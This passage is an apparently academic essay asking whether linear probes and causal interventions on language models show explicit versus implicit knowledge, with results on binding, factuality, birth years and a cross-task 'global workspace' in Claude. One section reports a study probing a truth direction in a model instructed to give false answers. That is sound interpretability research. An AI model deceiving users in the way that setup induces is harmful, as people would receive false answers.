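The measure of Xu and colleagues gives a starker result than the accuracies. Among linear readers that turn their sum into a probability with the S-shaped logistic function, the best one given only $a$ and $b$ assigns a probability of 50% every time, because any improvement in three cases would be matched or outweighed by the loss in the fourth. The usable information is therefore 0 bits, out of the 1 bit that $a$ and $b$ contain. Adding $h$ raises it to 1 bit.

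This looks a lot like redescription, which also changes the format of information the mind already has so that more processes can use it. This resemblance is the best reason to treat linear decodability as the mark of E1.

### From "could be read" to "is read"

The argument has two premises. Content at E1 is content available to other processes, and linearly decodable content is available to any linear reader. These premises supposedly imply that linearly decodable content is at E1.

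The argument uses "available" in two senses. In Karmiloff-Smith's theory, E1 content is available to other processes in the same child, whereas linearly decodable content is available to a reader that a researcher could build. The probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the child or the network contains such a reader.

Suppose a network has two parts. One sorts pictures by colour and has a unit that turns on for red, but the unit is connected only to that part's output. The other names fruit and often confuses limes with small red apples. A probe on the red unit would be right every time, but the fruit-naming part has no access to the unit and would keep making its mistakes. The information about red is therefore at Level I.

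Nothing about Level I suggests that its contents should be hard to decode. A four-year-old who balances a block by feel needs an accurate signal of which way it is tipping, in a form that can guide her next movement. A neuroscientist who recorded from the right cells might well recover the direction of tilt from a weighted sum of their activity. But the rest of the child's mind can't use the signal, for example to predict how another block will behave.

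A defender of the argument could object that information is available whenever something could use it, even if nothing is using it. A six-year-old's idea about balancing stays at E1 while she is eating lunch. Transformers also seem to suit the argument better than the two-part network does, because every later layer takes its input from the residual stream, where the linearly decodable information is held.

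The objection is right about the path, but E1 also requires that the child already have processes that can use the information. After training, the weights of each later component are fixed, and the component responds only to directions in the residual stream that those weights pick out. A probe has newly trained weights, which may match nothing in the network. So a successful probe shows that the network could learn to read this information with a little more training. Baker and colleagues make a similar distinction about usable formats, noting that information in one brain area isn't usable by a second area unless activity in the first can influence the second, however neatly the first area encodes it.

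Their scheme distinguishes four features that the argument conflates: carrying information, being useful for the system's goals, being in a usable format and being used. A state may have some of these features and lack others. The retina's signals about an object are useful to nearly any animal, but they are not in a linearly decodable format. The texture of a maze's walls might be perfectly decodable from the brain of a rat looking for cheese there, yet make no difference to its search.

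Baker and colleagues also warn that the later of their three levels (information, usability and use) need not include the earlier ones. A rat's brain activity may represent a route it is only imagining. This activity could help the rat plan, so it counts as usable, but it doesn't carry information about where the rat is now. Researchers also have evidence that frogs use certain neural activity to detect prey, but they haven't established its format or exact content.

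The psychological levels are ordered because redescription needs an earlier representation to work on, so E1 presupposes Level I. Treating decodability as a level above mere information, and causal use as a level above decodability, imposes an order that the tests don't have.

### When the probe does the work

The second premise is also weak because the probe itself learns and may contribute part of the answer, so a correct prediction doesn't show that the whole answer was available in the activation. For example, a probe trained to predict parts of speech could score well by learning that the activation for "walk" goes with the label "verb", and the same for thousands of other words, even if nothing in the activations marks verbs as a class.

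Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check whether a probe is memorising labels. The researcher assigns every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and relabels the sentences to match, so that "walk" might always count as a preposition. No language model could have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks that predicted parts of speech about equally well. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies the same method to part-of-speech labels in African languages.

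Results from control tasks can also be hard to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that probes a model by prompting it. The method scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. That gap, called selectivity, was the smallest of any probe in the comparison, although other tests in the paper pointed the opposite way. The paper attributes this to the assumption that random labels measure only what the probe has learned. This explanation seems right, because an activation that identifies the word already contains everything the random task depends on, and some activations make that information easier to extract than others.

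Researchers now also tailor controls to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a written chain of reasoning would lead to success when patched into another run. States from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could have done well from position alone. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, so they had evidently detected more than position.

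A good control strengthens the evidence that the information is in the activation and that a weak reader can extract it. But it can't fix the argument about E1, because the probe on the red unit would pass any control task and the fruit-naming part would still have no access to the colour.

### Used but not linearly encoded

The argument also fails in the other direction, because a system can use information that no linear probe recovers. Suppose a layer contains $a$ and $b$ from the example above, and the MLP in the next layer computes $h$. A linear probe for "exactly one is on" is at most 75% accurate at the earlier layer and 100% accurate at the later one. The mapping would put the information at Level I in the earlier layer and at E1 in the later one, even though the later layer uses what the earlier one supplied to produce the network's right answer.

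The retina is a real case of this kind. Object identity is not linearly decodable there, but Baker and colleagues point out that everyone with normal vision has a specialised decoder for it in the rest of the visual system. They compare the retina's output to an encrypted file, which represents its contents only to someone who has the key. They also think that linear decoding may underestimate what the brain can read, because single neurons can perform some nonlinear operations. It may also overestimate it, because a probe can draw on every recorded cell at once, while each neuron connects to only a fraction of the others.

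Restricting the readers to linear ones lets the measure of usable information distinguish a layer where the network has already computed something from a layer where it hasn't. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information and low usable information, and a more powerful class of readers would close that gap. But if the class includes anything the network can compute in its remaining layers, then almost everything the network will ever work out is already usable in the first layer, or in the text itself, and the measure no longer separates the two kinds of layer. This is a sensible reason to use linear probes, but it has no special connection to the divide between Level I and E1.

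### Probes and the content of a known fact

Dienes and Perner's hierarchy suits probes better because its levels depend on which distinctions a system's internal states register, rather than on how many processes can read those states. A probe that can separate the two sides of a distinction is therefore at least testing the kind of property that defines the levels.

Linearity helps settle what counts as one state, which Dienes and Perner's definition leaves open. The retina produces a different pattern for every photograph, so its patterns differ between cats and dogs, but it has no state that all cats share. If a linear probe can sort new photographs of cats from new photographs of dogs, the patterns for cats have something in common, at least in that they all lie on the same side of one boundary. Dienes and Perner also require the state to have the function of indicating cats, which a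 probe can't show.

At the lowest step in the hierarchy, only a property has to be explicit. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences on BLiMP, a standard collection of sentence pairs, and then tested them on a separate set of synthetic sentences. In three models from the Llama and Gemma families, the AUROC was 0.97 or 0.98. Because the test sentences came from a different source, the probes had to generalize to new stimuli, as Kriegeskorte and Douglas demand of a cat-and-dog decoder. Such a probe needs to find only the property. The model is given one sentence at a time, so no internal state has to record which sentence is grammatical, as in the naming game with one animal.

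### Who is the nurse?

When a text describes two individuals, a list of properties doesn't show which individual has which property. Suppose the text says that Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist. Probes that detect "Greg", "Laura", "nurse" and "physicist" would give the same results if the jobs were swapped. The naming game with two animals posed the same problem, and the solution is again predication, which attaches each property to an individual.

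*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) was an early attempt to probe for whole propositions. In one of its settings, Alchemy, the contents of a row of beakers change as the text goes on. The probe compared the model's activations with encoded sentences such as "the second beaker has" followed by an amount and a colour, and chose the final state that fitted best. For the second beaker, it used the activations over the words that described that beaker at the start. The design ties a property to an individual, but the researchers decided in advance where to look for each individual's information.

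Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, looked for the attachment itself. They used a 13-billion-parameter model, Tulu 2, and short passages about two people, each with a name, a country, an occupation and a favourite food. A passage therefore contained six facts of the form "Greg is a nurse". The method had two steps:

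1. Linear probes scanned the activation at each word and reported whether it stood for one of the known names, countries, occupations or foods.
2. A similarity score then matched every country, occupation and food to one of the names.

The score uses a subspace of only 50 directions, out of the 5,120 dimensions of an activation. If $h_s$ and $h_t$ are the activations at two words, the columns of $U$ are the 50 directions and $S$ contains a weight for each, the score is

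$$d(s,t) = h_s^{\top}\, U S^2 U^{\top} h_t$$

The measure is high when the two activations are similar within the subspace. The activations for "Greg" and "nurse" have little in common overall, but if the model has linked the two words, their activations have similar values in the subspace.

On passages built from simple templates, the linear probes for single properties found exactly the right set of values 99% or 100% of the time, depending on the kind of property. The full method got all six facts right in 97% of passages. When Feng and colleagues replaced the 50 directions with 50 random ones, that figure dropped to zero, and the overlap between the proposed and true facts fell from 0.99 to 0.33. That is about what guessing would produce. If three of the six matches are right, the proposed and true facts together make nine different facts, of which they share three. So the probes could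 still decode the properties, but the method could no longer tell which person each one belonged to.

The method was less accurate on harder text. It got all six facts right in 55% of passages that another model had rewritten as short stories, and in 26% after translation into Spanish. Many of the errors were partial, with overlaps of 0.90 and 0.78. Some errors came from the first step, where the probe for foods was completely right in only 58% of the Spanish passages.

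Feng and colleagues also intervened by giving the model passages about three people, swapping the contents of the subspace between two of the names, and asking which attribute belonged to whom. The model then tended to answer as if those two people had exchanged attributes. Random subspaces didn't have this effect unless the swap also exchanged the names themselves. The directions came from passages about two people, so their success with three is some evidence that they carry a general way of linking things. The similarity score worked less well with three people and did not clearly separate the second from the third.

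This is another case in which a model uses content that a linear probe on a single activation may miss. The score multiplies numbers from one activation by numbers from another, whereas a linear probe only adds. Such a probe might show from the activation at "nurse" that the word belongs to the first person in the passage, but not that this person is Greg. The network can multiply across activations, because an attention head sets how much to copy from one position to another by multiplying numbers computed from both. "Greg" may also be linearly decodable at "nurse", but the swaps indicate that the model's answers depend on the match.

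A fixed probe can fail even when the structure it looks for is stable. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports a subspace that encodes links between entities and their relations, but whose position shifts between contexts. The shifts followed a consistent pattern, and correcting for them improved the fit considerably. A decoder that adjusts to the context could therefore succeed where one with fixed weights and a fixed threshold would fail.

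### Who did what to whom

Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested a different kind of attachment, between a participant and a role. "The doctor treated the nurse" and "the nurse treated the doctor" involve the same people and the same action, so a list of concepts would be the same for both. The researchers wrote 2,400 sentences about three pairs of people, varying word order and construction so that the first noun was not always the agent, the one doing the treating. They then trained linear probes to identify the agent.

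They compared the whole activation with its J-space component. The J-space is a sparse set of activation directions that, on average across contexts, make a language model more likely to say particular words. Because this component has far fewer dimensions, they also tested a random subspace of the same size. The accuracies below are from the last token of the sentence, and guessing would give 0.5.

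| What the probe read | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| Activation without its J-space part | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| Random subspace | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.590 |
| J-space | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.574 |

Who did what is easy to decode from the whole activation but hard to decode from the directions most closely tied to words. A linear probe might have been too weak to decode this from the J-space, so Dawlah and colleagues also used quadratic probes, which can multiply pairs of inputs. With these probes, decoding from the J-space was still no better than from the random subspace.

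The high accuracies in the top row hold only when the probe was trained on the same pair of people. When the researchers trained it on some pairs and tested it on a new one, accuracy at the last token fell below chance, both for the whole activation and for the parts. At the token for the person in question, accuracy for the Qwen model's whole activation was only 0.594. The paper attributes the below-chance results to the probing setup. Still, by the standard that neuroscientists apply to cats and dogs, the results show a difference between "doctor as agent" and "nurse as agent", but not that the models encode "agent" in one linear format for everyone. The models' own answers about who did what were correct in 79% to 99% of cases.

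Deleting the ten most active J-space directions at the participant's token in Gemma-3-27B-IT cut its accuracy on roles from 0.990 to 0.740. Its accuracy on another question about the participants stayed at 0.920, and deleting random directions did almost no comparable damage. This doesn't establish that the model uses something at the participant's token that a linear probe would miss, because the decoding failure in the table was at the last token, where the same deletion made no difference. In the other two models, the deletion caused no damage specific to roles.

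### True now, or merely mentioned

The next step in Dienes and Perner's hierarchy is factuality, which separates a cat that is there now from one in a story or in the past. A probe for "cat" can't distinguish these cases, because the word may be equally present in all of them.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses a design that distinguishes past from present. The model reads about objects in numbered boxes, and the probes read its activation at the last token, "the", when one particular box is in question. For each of 100 objects, one probe predicts whether the text has mentioned it and another whether it is in that box at the end. A third kind of probe predicts which box, if any, the object is in. In one example, the text mentions nine objects, and all but one, a jar, are still in a box at the end. A model that kept only a list of mentioned objects would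 treat the jar like the other eight, so the jar is a better test of factuality than any of them.

Accuracy can be misleading in this design. Only three of the 100 objects are in the box, so a probe for presence that always output "no" would be right 97% of the time, and a probe for mention that did the same would be right 91% of the time. The informative cases are those in which an object is either mentioned or present, but not both.

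Linear probes can also separate true statements from false ones in large language models, and some work on topics absent from their training data. This controls for mention fairly well, since "Paris is in Italy" mentions Paris just as much as "Paris is in France" does. But factuality in Dienes and Perner's hierarchy requires the system to have one state for "it is a fact that this is a cat" and another for "in the story, this is a cat". This is not quite the distinction between true and false, since a novel may contain many true sentences about Paris and a person may sincerely state something false about it.

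A researcher could train a probe on that contrast by putting the same sentences in news reports and in fairy tales. The probe would probably succeed, but perhaps only because later activations still carry traces of "once upon a time". Those traces could be decodable even if the model drew the same conclusions from the fairy tale as from the news. To rule this out, the researcher would have to change the state the probe had found and see whether the model then treated the cat in the fairy tale as real.

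## Whether causal use separates explicit from implicit knowledge

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that a successful probe does not show whether later layers use the information it found. An intervention can show this, and in the mapping a successful intervention counts as a sign of Level E1. But knowledge can be used without being explicit, as when a cyclist relies on her sense of balance for the whole ride but can say almost nothing about it.

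### Removing and exchanging

Researchers intervene in two ways. One is ablation, which removes a piece of information. When $\alpha$ is 1, Hao and Linzen's formula subtracts the part of the activation that lies along the number directions, and the rest of the network runs on what is left. If the network needs the number at this point and has no other copy, it should now choose between singular and plural verbs at random. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced a version called amnesic probing, which removes what a probe has learned to read and measures how much the model's performance drops. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports their finding that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much the task depends on the information.

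Removing something from a network can overstate or understate how much the network uses it. Performance may fall because the removal disrupted something else. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, give the example of zebra finches. Suddenly silencing a song region disrupts their singing immediately, whereas permanent damage causes only a temporary deficit, because the sudden change also disturbs circuits downstream. Performance may also hold up even though the network normally uses what the researcher removed. For example, when researchers disable attention heads in a language model, later components can partly compensate.

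The other kind of intervention is an interchange, which replaces a value in one run with its value from another. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate it with a small circuit that takes two pairs of objects as input. Unit $B_1$ is on if the first two objects match, $B_2$ is on if the second two match, and the output is "yes" if $B_1$ and $B_2$ have the same value. For two diamonds and two smiling faces, both units are on and the output is "yes". The researcher then runs the circuit on two diamonds, a smiling face and a frowning one, and records that $B_2$ is off. When she repeats the first run with $B_2$ switched off, the output is "no", which is the correct answer for faces that differ, although the faces in this run are the same.

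The same can be done along a direction $u$ of length 1, where $u \cdot h$ measures how far an activation $h$ extends along it. With $h'$ as the activation from the other run, the exchange is

$$\tilde{h} = h + (u \cdot h' - u \cdot h)\,u$$

This is a better test than removal because it should produce a particular new answer, which damage alone would rarely do. The model counts as using the information causally if its output changes to the answer that fits the new value and if changes along random directions don't have the same effect. The output must also remain intelligible. Tiwari and colleagues, for example, asked their model to answer "True" or "False" and interpreted an effect only if the model still gave one of those answers.

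### A unit that the output ignores

Suppose a network has two units that carry subject number. It chooses "are" over "is" when its logit margin, $2h_1 + 0h_2$, is positive.

| Subject | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Margin | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the author | −1.2 | −1.0 | −2.4 | is |
| the authors | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.6 | are |
| the author near the teachers | 0.3 | −0.9 | 0.6 | are (wrong) |

A probe that outputs "plural" whenever $h_2$ is positive is right for all three sentences, and we can suppose that it is right for 99% of new ones. If we replace the value of $h_2$ for "the author" with its value for "the authors", the margin stays at $2 \times (-1.2) + 0 \times 1.1 = -2.4$. Setting $h_2$ to zero doesn't change the margin either. Exchanging $h_1$ instead raises it to 1.6, and the network chooses "are". In the third sentence, the probe recovers the correct number even though the network gets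 the verb wrong.

Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, found a case like this in a small network that takes a pendulum's current state and predicts its state a moment later. A linear probe recovered the pendulum's energy from the hidden layer essentially perfectly ($R^2 = 1.00$, where $R^2$ is the share of the variation that the probe accounts for). Liao and Cao then replaced the energy value with one from another state. The resulting changes in the prediction were almost uncorrelated with the changes in energy (correlation −0.01), and the effect was smaller than that of a random direction. A pendulum's angle and speed already determine its next state, so the network can predict that state without first computing the energy.

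Liao and Cao also trained a new output on the same hidden layer to predict how far the pendulum would swing, which does depend on energy. Exchanging the energy value now changed the answer almost exactly as it should, with a correlation of 0.97. They conclude that whether a model uses a quantity depends on what its training rewards. The experiment supports the weaker claim that the energy was available in a usable format, because the hidden layer stayed frozen and the new output was trained on top of it, much like a probe. That availability makes it more striking that the original output did not use the energy.

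The difference can affect performance. Liao and Cao compared models from which a probe could recover the right quantity equally well ($R^2 = 1.00$). One model was 7.2 times as accurate as another on inputs unlike those in training, a gap that interventions indicated but probing did not.

In language models the separation is less clean. Tiwari and colleagues studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to give wrong answers about factual statements. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation down into a small number of active features, and ranked the features both by how closely they matched the probe's direction and by how strongly they affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common. Removing features that ranked highly in both reversed the model's answer for 13% to 27% of the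 statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe reversed about 6%, and removing random features reversed 1%. When the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap between the shared and probe-only features narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. Much of what the probe read therefore had little effect on the answers, though more than random features did.

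### When the researcher changes the wrong thing

Someone who intervened only on $h_2$ in the two-unit network would conclude that the network doesn't use subject number, though it does. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows that probes can cause this mistake. The researchers studied the birth years of named people in Llama-2-7B, where earlier work had already found a direction that affects the output. The model had to continue a sentence saying the person "was born in 19", so its next digit gave the decade. The researchers chose a direction in three ways and swapped the value along it between people.

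| How they chose the direction | Error in reading the birth year | Error in the decade after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.067 | 13.7 |
| Regression with a penalty on large weights | 0.251 | 7.1 |
| Search for the direction whose exchange works best | 0.689 | 6.4 |

Always guessing the average birth year would give a reading error of 1. The error after the exchange measures how far the model's decade is from that of the person who supplied the new value. Without any intervention, this error was 13.7. The direction that was best for reading the birth year was therefore useless for changing it.

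The cause lies in how regression assigns weights. If we describe the activations in terms of directions that vary independently, the weight on each one is

$$w = \frac{\text{covariance with the birth year}}{\text{variance along the direction}}$$

The probe's weight on a direction is its covariance divided by its variance. A direction with a covariance of 5 and a variance of 100 gets a weight of 0.05, while one with a covariance of 0.005 and a variance of 0.01 gets a weight of 0.5, ten times as much. The probe can therefore rely on low-variance directions that the network does not use. A penalty on large weights adds a constant to the denominator, which has little effect on the first direction's weight but greatly reduces the second's.

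Emneby and colleagues tested each reading on the same 8,000 people they had used to fit it, so the low error of ordinary regression is probably due in part to chance patterns. But regression failed in the same way on a toy transformer for which they used every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. A failed intervention is therefore evidence that a network does not use some information only if the researcher has good reason to think she changed the network's representation of it.

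### Maps that are too flexible

A successful intervention can also be misleading. To exchange a variable, a researcher has to find it, often by learning a reversible map from the activation to new coordinates. She replaces some of the coordinates with those from another run, converts the result back into an activation and lets the network finish. She then adjusts the map until these exchanges have the effects her hypothesis predicts. A map that can only rotate the activation space can do little more than select directions.

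In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task. The assumptions include that no two inputs produce the same activation, and that every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output. An unrestricted map can rearrange activations one by one, so that exchanging any variable the researcher chooses produces an activation that happens to give the required answer. The exchange then succeeds because of the map, although the researcher attributes the success to the network.

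A further test used Pythia, a family of language models. In a typical text, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The hypothesis was that the model represents whether the giver is the person named first or second. With a flexible map, exchanging this variable between texts produced the predicted name every time, even in models that still had random weights and could not do the task. With rotations, the success rate came close to this only in a fully trained model.

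Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem, and they even accept that such a network implements all of these algorithms in a minimal sense. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the system does with new inputs. If a child compares pairs of faces in the way the circuit does, she should also be able to compare pairs of arrows that point up or down. If she can't, she wasn't representing sameness in general. A mapping that explains her success must therefore also predict how she handles new inputs, and restricting the mapping to linear functions may be one way to achieve this.

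Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the network encodes the variable linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how much flexibility is too much. Testing the map on new cases seems safer, because it doesn't presuppose how the network encodes the variable. This test also showed the problem in their own experiment, where a flexible map failed on names it had not been trained on. Linear maps need the same test, because they sometimes did better than the model itself, which suggests that they too had learned part of the task.

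### Implicit knowledge has effects

The mapping places knowledge at E1 if an intervention passes all these checks, but Level I knowledge can also meet the definition of causal use. The four-year-old who balances blocks by feel has Level I knowledge, and it controls what her hands do. If an experimenter could replace the signal for "tipping left" in her brain with the one for "tipping right", she would push the block the wrong way. This would show causal use, even though her knowledge would still be confined to one procedure.

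Perner and Dienes defend the same point against commentators who thought that implicit knowledge, as the two define it, would have no effects. They reply that someone whose mind can only tell lions from domestic cats will still smile at a cat and run from a lion. Her internal state controls her behaviour even if it represents only the property of being a cat or a lion. The fact that *this* animal is the cat remains implicit, but it also matters causally, because this animal produced the state and smiling would be inappropriate if there were no cat. Perner and Dienes conclude that explicit content has its effects through differences between internal states, whereas the effects of implicit content depend on the person's surroundings.

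A researcher can swap the state for "cat" with the state for "dog" in a player of the naming game only if the player has a state for which animal it is. A successful swap therefore shows that this one piece of content is explicit in Dienes and Perner's technical sense, which gives interventions a definite but limited place in their hierarchy. An intervention can also show that a state can misrepresent something, which a probe can't. Dienes and Perner require this of any state that represents, and Geiger and colleagues likewise require information, use and the possibility of error. The circuit with $B_2$ switched off meets the last condition because it treats matching faces as different and so gives a wrong answer.

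But all this can happen at the lowest level of the hierarchy, where Dienes and Perner place blindsight. The patient's state for "square" guides his guess, and replacing that state with the one for "circle" would presumably change the guess.

Explicit knowledge can also go unused. An adult who can explain a skill may use the old Level I procedure when she is in a hurry. If an experimenter altered her explicit idea at that moment, her performance might not change, though she would explain the skill differently afterwards. Use in a particular task is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for knowledge to be explicit.

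The same applies to BERT. It uses the subject's number, but so do English speakers, whose knowledge of agreement is implicit. A successful intervention shows that the network uses the information in its own processing, not just that a researcher can extract it. This is a good reason to say that the network knows something, but it doesn't make the knowledge explicit.

### One cause behind many performances

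Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge defines more precisely what such an intervention can establish. Budding sets out three conditions. First, a system's inputs and outputs must mean something. Second, where several of its responses follow a common pattern in meaning, a single component, which Davies calls a causal common factor, must help to produce all of them. Third, the inputs that fit the pattern must share some physical property that engages this component.

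Budding illustrates the second condition with a network that completes sentences about landmarks with "Paris" or "Berlin". The network might use one mechanism for everything about the Eiffel Tower, or it might have memorised each sentence separately. Either way, it would give the same answers to the sentences it was trained on. But changing the shared mechanism would change every answer about the tower, whereas changing a memorised link would affect only one sentence. This causal difference offers a reply to an objection that the philosopher W. V. Quine raised against Chomsky. Quine asked what makes one set of rules the set that guides a speaker, if several sets fit what she says and she can't state any of them. On Davies's account, the causes of her speech determine which rules guide her, and an experiment can in principle uncover those causes.

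Davies thought that networks would fail the third condition. A network's internal pattern for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two inputs may share no property that could engage the same mechanism. Budding replies that the account does not require an identical property. Language models assign similar vectors to words with similar meanings, and this may be enough to send related inputs through the same mechanism.

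Budding's evidence that this happens comes from the edited model that placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. After Meng and colleagues' edits, answers to differently worded questions about the same fact usually changed too, while most unrelated answers stayed the same. This is roughly what a common factor predicts. The factor's location is less certain, because Peter Hase and colleagues found that edits worked about as well in places other than the one where Meng's method had located the fact. The evidence for the third condition, that similar inputs take the same route, is also indirect. Budding infers it largely from the fact that the edits generalise, which is also her evidence for a common factor.

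Davies's account helps with the question of whether a network that represents "singular" for one sentence also knows the rule for subject-verb agreement. Hao and Linzen changed BERT's activations along the same few directions in many sentences, and the verbs changed accordingly. This suggests that one mechanism handles agreement for many subjects, rather than a separate one for each noun. If so, BERT has tacit knowledge of the rule in its weights, and Hao and Linzen found evidence of it by changing the temporary representations of number that the rule applies to.

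Budding calls a rule explicit if an observer can read it off the system, for instance from a program's source code, so her contrast between tacit and explicit isn't Karmiloff-Smith's. But she mentions the philosopher Gareth Evans's reason for doubting that tacit knowledge is knowledge at all, which is much closer to the psychological levels. Tacit knowledge of grammar operates when people form sentences and in few other circumstances, whereas people can use a belief for many purposes. Level I differs from E1 in much the same way. An experiment that changes subject number and looks only at the next verb can show that the choices of verb have a common cause, but not whether anything else in the network can use it.

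## Use across many tasks as a test for the first explicit level

Knowledge at E1 is available to processes other than the one it began in. To test for this, a researcher has to make the same change to a representation in different tasks.

### What the test has to show

In the imaginary network, one part sorts pictures by colour and another names fruit. If a researcher turns on the network's red unit while it is processing a picture of a lime, the first part puts the lime in the red group, but the fruit-naming part is unaffected because it has no access to the unit. If the colour were at E1, the fruit-naming part would also become more likely to output "apple".

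For a convincing result, the researcher must change the output in every task with the same intervention, because a separate search for each task could find a separate representation for each. The new outputs must also differ from task to task in the way the new content predicts. Suppose a researcher swaps France for China inside a language model. If the model then answers "China" to every question, the swap has only made it output that word. If it answers "Beijing" when asked for the capital and "Asia" when asked for the continent, two computations have each used the new country. The tasks must also be different enough that a single procedure couldn't perform them all, which is partly a matter of judgement.

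If swapping a representation redirects the network's output in one task but not in others that need the same information, that is evidence against the representation being at E1. A swap that fails in every task is much weaker evidence, because the researcher may have changed the wrong thing, as happened with the birth years. The most informative experiments therefore include at least one task in which the swap works.

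### From an activation to a list of words

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ran tests of this kind on Anthropic's Claude models. They first looked for representations that a model could put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to output, immediately or later in the text.

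Changing the activation at one layer and position alters the final-layer activation at that position and all later ones. For small enough changes, the effect is proportional to the change, and a table of numbers called a Jacobian matrix records the proportions. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is how much the $i$th number of the final activation changes per unit change in the $j$th number of the earlier activation.

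A Jacobian from a single text reflects whatever the model is doing with a concept there. In a question about legs, for example, "spider" may push the model towards "8", while in a question about webs it may push it towards "silk". To find what the activation generally disposes the model to say, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobians over a thousand texts and over all pairs of positions in which $t'$ is the same as $t$ or later:

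$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{l,\,t}}\right]$$

The lens replaces all the layers after layer $l$ with this one matrix. It then does what the model does after its last layer, which is to rescale the result, multiply it by a fixed matrix $W_U$ to get a logit for every token, and turn the logits into probabilities with the standard formula, called softmax:

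$$\text{lens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_l h_l)\big)$$

The output is a ranked list of words. When Claude reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list at some middle layers includes "spider", although that word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In roughly the first third of the network, the lists are mostly noise.

Each row of $W_U J_l$ is a direction in activation space that belongs to one token, called a lens vector. The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so a combination of enough lens vectors could reproduce almost any activation. The J-space therefore contains only sparse combinations. If $v_w$ is the lens vector for token $w$, the researchers split an activation into two parts,

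$$h = \sum_{w} a_w v_w + r$$

where no weight $a_w$ is negative and at most $k$ of them are above zero. The sum is the J-space part and $r$ is the remainder. They usually set $k$ to 25 or less, because about 25 lens vectors are typically active at once. The J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

To swap Spanish for French, the researchers work out how much of each of the two lens vectors the activation contains. If these amounts are $c_S$ and $c_F$, they exchange them:

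$$\tilde{h} = h + (c_S - c_F)(v_F - v_S)$$

With $c_S = 3$ and $c_F = 0.5$, the swap subtracts 2.5 units of the Spanish vector and adds 2.5 units of the French one. The part of the activation perpendicular to both vectors stays the same. Unlike the exchanges described earlier, this one doesn't need a value from another run.

### One swap and sixteen questions

Gurnee and colleagues tested use across tasks with countries, months, animals and number words. For each category, they wrote four kinds of prompt, each requiring a different fact about the same thing, such as "the capital of France is" and "most people in France speak". They swapped France for another country at every token position across a band of middle layers, in the same way for every prompt. When they swapped in China, the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models*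 (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the currency also changed to the yuan.

Each category had four items, which gives twelve possible swaps for each of the sixteen kinds of prompt, or 192 trials. The answer that fitted the new item became the model's top output in 76 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) when the researchers doubled the size of the change. Without the doubling, swaps between countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, and swaps between number words in none of 48. The remaining 34 successes came from months and animals, mostly months.

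This is good evidence of use across tasks for countries, but much weaker for the other categories. The failures are inconclusive because they occurred mostly where the original item's lens vector was barely active, leaving little to exchange. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space or represent them along directions that the lens vectors miss.

The problem doesn't affect all numbers. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it computes 21 and then 42 on the way to 49. Replacing 42 with 63 greatly raised the probability of 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 raised the probability of 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The same number made different answers more likely depending on which intermediate result it replaced, so the swaps did more than make the model likelier to output a particular word.

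The swap shows that different computations can use the country in a common format, but not that they get it from one place. The researchers changed every position and many layers, so if the model stored a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, and all the copies lay along the same direction, they would have changed several copies at once. Anthropic's claim that the swap would have affected at most one kind of question if there were separate copies is therefore too strong. For E1, a common format is probably enough, because redescription is supposed to put knowledge into a format that other processes can use.

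The network's weights also suggest a common format. In the middle layers, the MLPs amplified lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, while directions that single neurons write to got no such boost.

Naming a country's capital and naming its continent both involve recalling a fact about the country, so a sceptic could treat them as one procedure with different inputs.

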